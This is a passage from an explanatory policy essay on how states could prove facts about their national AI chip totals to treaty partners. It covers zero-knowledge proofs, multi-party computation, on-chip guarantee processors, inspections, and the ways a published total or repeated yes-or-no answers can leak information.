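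A government that has seen all its firms' reports can produce this proof alone. If nobody has seen all the reports, the firms have to produce it together by multi-party computation, which is slower and more complicated.

The closest working prototype tracks warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) gives each warhead a "passport", a chain of sealed records of its movements, repairs and eventual dismantling. After each such event, the warhead's owner sends the other country a new sealed record and a proof that the record obeys the treaty's rules. One rule is that a warhead's journey must take a plausible time and end at a permitted place. The rules came out of discussions with retired American officials who had worked on warhead inventories. From time to time, each country can ask the other to open parts of a record. The sealed records hide even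 the number of warheads, although the other country can count the updates.

A computer with 64 GB of memory took about 37 minutes to prepare and produce each proof, and the recipient needed less than 25 milliseconds to check it. At that speed, one machine would need about 70 years to produce a proof for each of a million chips, although many machines could share the work. A registry with one record for each data centre would have only hundreds or thousands of entries. Much of the time is spent on two hash functions, one American and one Russian, which Perry and Zhukov used because neither government trusts the other's. A newer kind of hash function, designed for such proofs, needs less than a hundredth as many steps as the American one.

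None of the prototype's listed rules adds up the warheads or compares the sum with a limit, so a chip treaty would need to add such a rule. The prototype also assumes that each country's internal database is accurate. Perry and Zhukov argue that it would be accurate, because a country that loses track of a warhead risks theft or terrorism, and keeping a second, false database would be dangerous too. This argument is much weaker for chips, because a company that leaves 5,000 of them out of its report endangers nobody and can still track them in its own records.

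### Tying the reports to real chips

Some proposals would have the chips themselves produce the reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with an AI chip and can monitor everything going in and out of the chip. The processor could sign statements about the chip's work, and software could combine statements from many chips into a claim such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without giving the exact figure. The same processors could presumably sign a statement of each chip's rated speed, which software could add up for a whole country.

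Researchers disagree about how soon this could work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the approach as difficult and expect it to take several years. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls these counters the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because they were made for debugging and firmware can access them. It also describes a design with 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip, which would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100 but would each be physically exposed. It cites another assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

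Instruments outside the chip may be easier to add to existing data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. They think a determined state could probably get around these instruments and the on-chip methods until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

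All this work is mainly about what chips are used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that records a cluster's traffic for later checking, and explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared chips to other work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) covers software that uses tools such as multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs to let outside researchers study a company's AI models. Baker and colleagues come closest to discussing a compute registry. They consider declarations of who owns which chips less sensitive than declarations of what the chips do, and suggest that the same privacy tools could protect both. No published design from 2025 or 2026 appears to work out how to compute a national total with these tools.

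Signed reports from chips would also prove a minimum better than a maximum. If 62,000 genuine chips sign, the country has at least 62,000. But a rival that wants to enforce a limit needs to know the maximum, and chips in a secret building would not sign. Comparing the signatures with the manufacturer's sales records would expose missing chips, but not when the country controls the factory, as China does with the plants that make Huawei's chips.

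### What the answer gives away

Multi-party computation protects respondent confidentiality by computing a total without revealing the entries, but it does nothing about the sensitivity of the total. If three firms use it to compute a total of 62,000 and publish the result, a foreign government learns exactly as much as it would if an ordinary statistics office had published the same figure. *The Good, The Bad, and The Ugly*, a talk by Kaptchuk, Benoit-Bryan and colleagues about using the method to survey art museum staff, lists among its lessons that multi-party computation provides no language for discussing how much a result discloses. Statisticians still have to apply their own tests before anyone publishes the result.

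Computing the total without seeing the entries doesn't fully protect the firms. Suppose the published total for firms A, B and C is 62,000 chips. If B and C pool their counts of 20,000 and 12,000, they can subtract 32,000 from the total and learn that A has 30,000. Whenever all the firms but one collude, they can learn the remaining firm's count this way. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the colluding firms need only the published total and their own records. The registry could prevent it by adding noise to the total, which would make it less accurate, or by not publishing the total.

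Collusion between the operators is worse, because it exposes every firm at once. If Boston University and the council had combined their data, they could have recovered each company's pay totals. Himmelsbach and colleagues argue that they never would, since both depend on their reputations and would be legally liable. Those deterrents may be enough for a pay survey, but a government could order two compute registry operators on its territory to hand over their data, and could then see every entry as in an ordinary registry. Operators in two rival countries would be much less likely to cooperate.

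To protect the total itself, a government has to release something weaker, such as a yes-or-no answer about whether the total is below a limit. But a rival that can keep asking about different limits will soon find the total anyway. For example, if it knows that a country has fewer than 4 million chips, it can ask whether the number is below 2 million, then whether it is below the middle of the remaining range, and so on, halving the range with each answer.

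| Yes-or-no answers | Width of the remaining range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000,000 chips |
| 4 | 250,000 |
| 8 | 15,625 |
| 12 | 977 |

Twelve honest answers about the same date therefore reveal the total to within 1,000 chips, although each proof alone reveals almost nothing. A treaty can guard against this by specifying one question and allowing no others. Multi-party computation makes this rule easier to keep. Boston University has to program every question before a session opens, which Himmelsbach and colleagues describe as a slight drawback for the council. This would be an advantage for a state with a secret total. Another lesson from the museum survey is that no party can run a new computation without the others, which would also help such a state.

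Proving even one fact about a total can reveal more than that fact. If a government proves each January that it has fewer than 5 million chips, then one year offers no proof, rivals will assume that it has passed 5 million. If they also know roughly how fast its stock of chips is growing, they can estimate by how much.

### False reports and outside evidence

Cryptography can show that nobody changed a number after reporting it, but not that the number was right. If B reports 15,000 chips instead of 20,000, the three firms will correctly add their reported figures to get 57,000. A zero-knowledge proof based on the false figure would be just as convincing as one based on the true one.

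Honest mistakes are also harder to find in a registry that hides its entries. When an operator enters a site's power in watts instead of kilowatts in the EU's database, an official can look for the absurd entry. In a registry with hidden entries, one such mistake could ruin the total, and officials couldn't tell which entry was wrong. Each firm could prove that its count lies in a plausible range, say from zero to 2 million chips. This would catch some thousandfold errors but not the 5,000 chips that B left out.

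Comparing two sets of secret records would catch more discrepancies than totalling one. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, suggests multi-party computation for government agencies that the law prevents from sharing data. Two such agencies could use it to make a comparison the Future of Life Institute proposed, between chip makers' sales and data centres' holdings, without exchanging any company's form. They would learn the size of any gap but not who had caused it.

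Inspectors still have to count chips. Commitments make their visits more useful, because a firm that has sealed its list of sites can't rewrite it after learning where the inspectors are going. But the visits also reveal part of what the cryptography was hiding. If inspectors pick 30 of a country's 300 sites at random and find an average of 10,000 chips, they can estimate the national total at 3 million. The state could hide the number of sites or choose which ones to open, but the inspectors would then have less reason to trust that the sample was fair. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge the same tension in their plan for North Korea.

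Sites missing from the list are the biggest weakness. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to detect, so a system is only as strong as its weakest check. Better proofs about declared chips add little if a state can leave other chips undeclared.

A rival can learn about the total without access to the registry. Satellite images show large campuses, and company accounts show sales. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Outside evidence also makes a weak statement more informative. ChinaTalk's figures put the chips on Chinese soil at the end of 2025 between 1.1 and 3.0 million H100e. Proof that China had fewer than 2 million would rule out more than half of that range. But outsiders would learn nothing new from the same proof by a country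 they already placed between 1.1 and 1.9 million.

### Simpler ways to protect a total

A trusted agency can do most of what multi-party computation does for firms. It collects their reports, keeps them secret by law and publishes the sum. It can also call a company about an odd figure, estimate figures for those that don't reply and answer new questions in later years. But spies will want to steal its database. Inside one country, the agency is usually the better choice, because the government needs many of the details anyway to plan its grid or enforce its export rules. Boston used cryptography only because nobody was willing to hold the data. Rival states have much the same problem, because neither would trust an agency that the other controlled.

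Delayed release protects a total because compute grows fast. Suppose a country waits two years and then announces that it had 1 million H100e. If its compute has doubled each year since, it now has 4 million, and if it has tripled each year, 9 million. That range is wider than the one outsiders can often work out from company accounts. But the old figure can still help a rival estimate how many chips smugglers delivered two years ago, and the same routes may still be open. A government could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each year's total immediately and reveal the total later, which would prove that it hadn't adjusted the figure with hindsight.

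Even a broad band can reveal a government's total fairly precisely when the total moves from one band to the next. Suppose a government says only whether it has 1 to 3 million H100e or 3 to 10 million, and its compute triples every year. If it publishes the band every quarter, its total grows by about 32 per cent between announcements, so in the quarter when it moves up a band, rivals can infer that it has between 3 and 3.95 million. If it publishes once a year, the total could be anything up to 9 million, and the band hides nearly as much as it was meant to. A government that uses bands should therefore announce them rarely.

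Publishing fewer breakdowns takes no extra effort and protects firms from having their holdings worked out by subtraction. It also hides which chip models a country has, information that can reveal more about smuggling than the total does. But it leaves the national total as exposed as before.

| Method | Who sees each firm's figure | What a rival learns about the total | Who could notice a false report |
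|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted agency, exact total | The agency | The exact figure | The agency or inspectors |
| Multi-party computation, exact total | Nobody, unless the operators collude | The exact figure | Inspectors |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a limit | The government, if it prepares the proof | That the total is within the limit | The government or inspectors |
| Delayed release | The agency | An old figure | The agency or inspectors |
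| Broad bands | The agency | A range, which narrows when the band changes | The agency or inspectors |
| Fewer breakdowns | The agency | The exact figure, but not the types of chip | The agency or inspectors |

A government could combine several of these methods. Its own agency would collect and check the reports. Each year the government would publish a sealed list of sites and a sealed total, and prove to its treaty partners that the total was within the limit. Inspectors would open a few entries and count the chips at those sites, and the government would open the total some years later. Its rivals would then have better evidence than Britain offers about its warheads, but only if the government let foreign inspectors into some of its companies' data centres.
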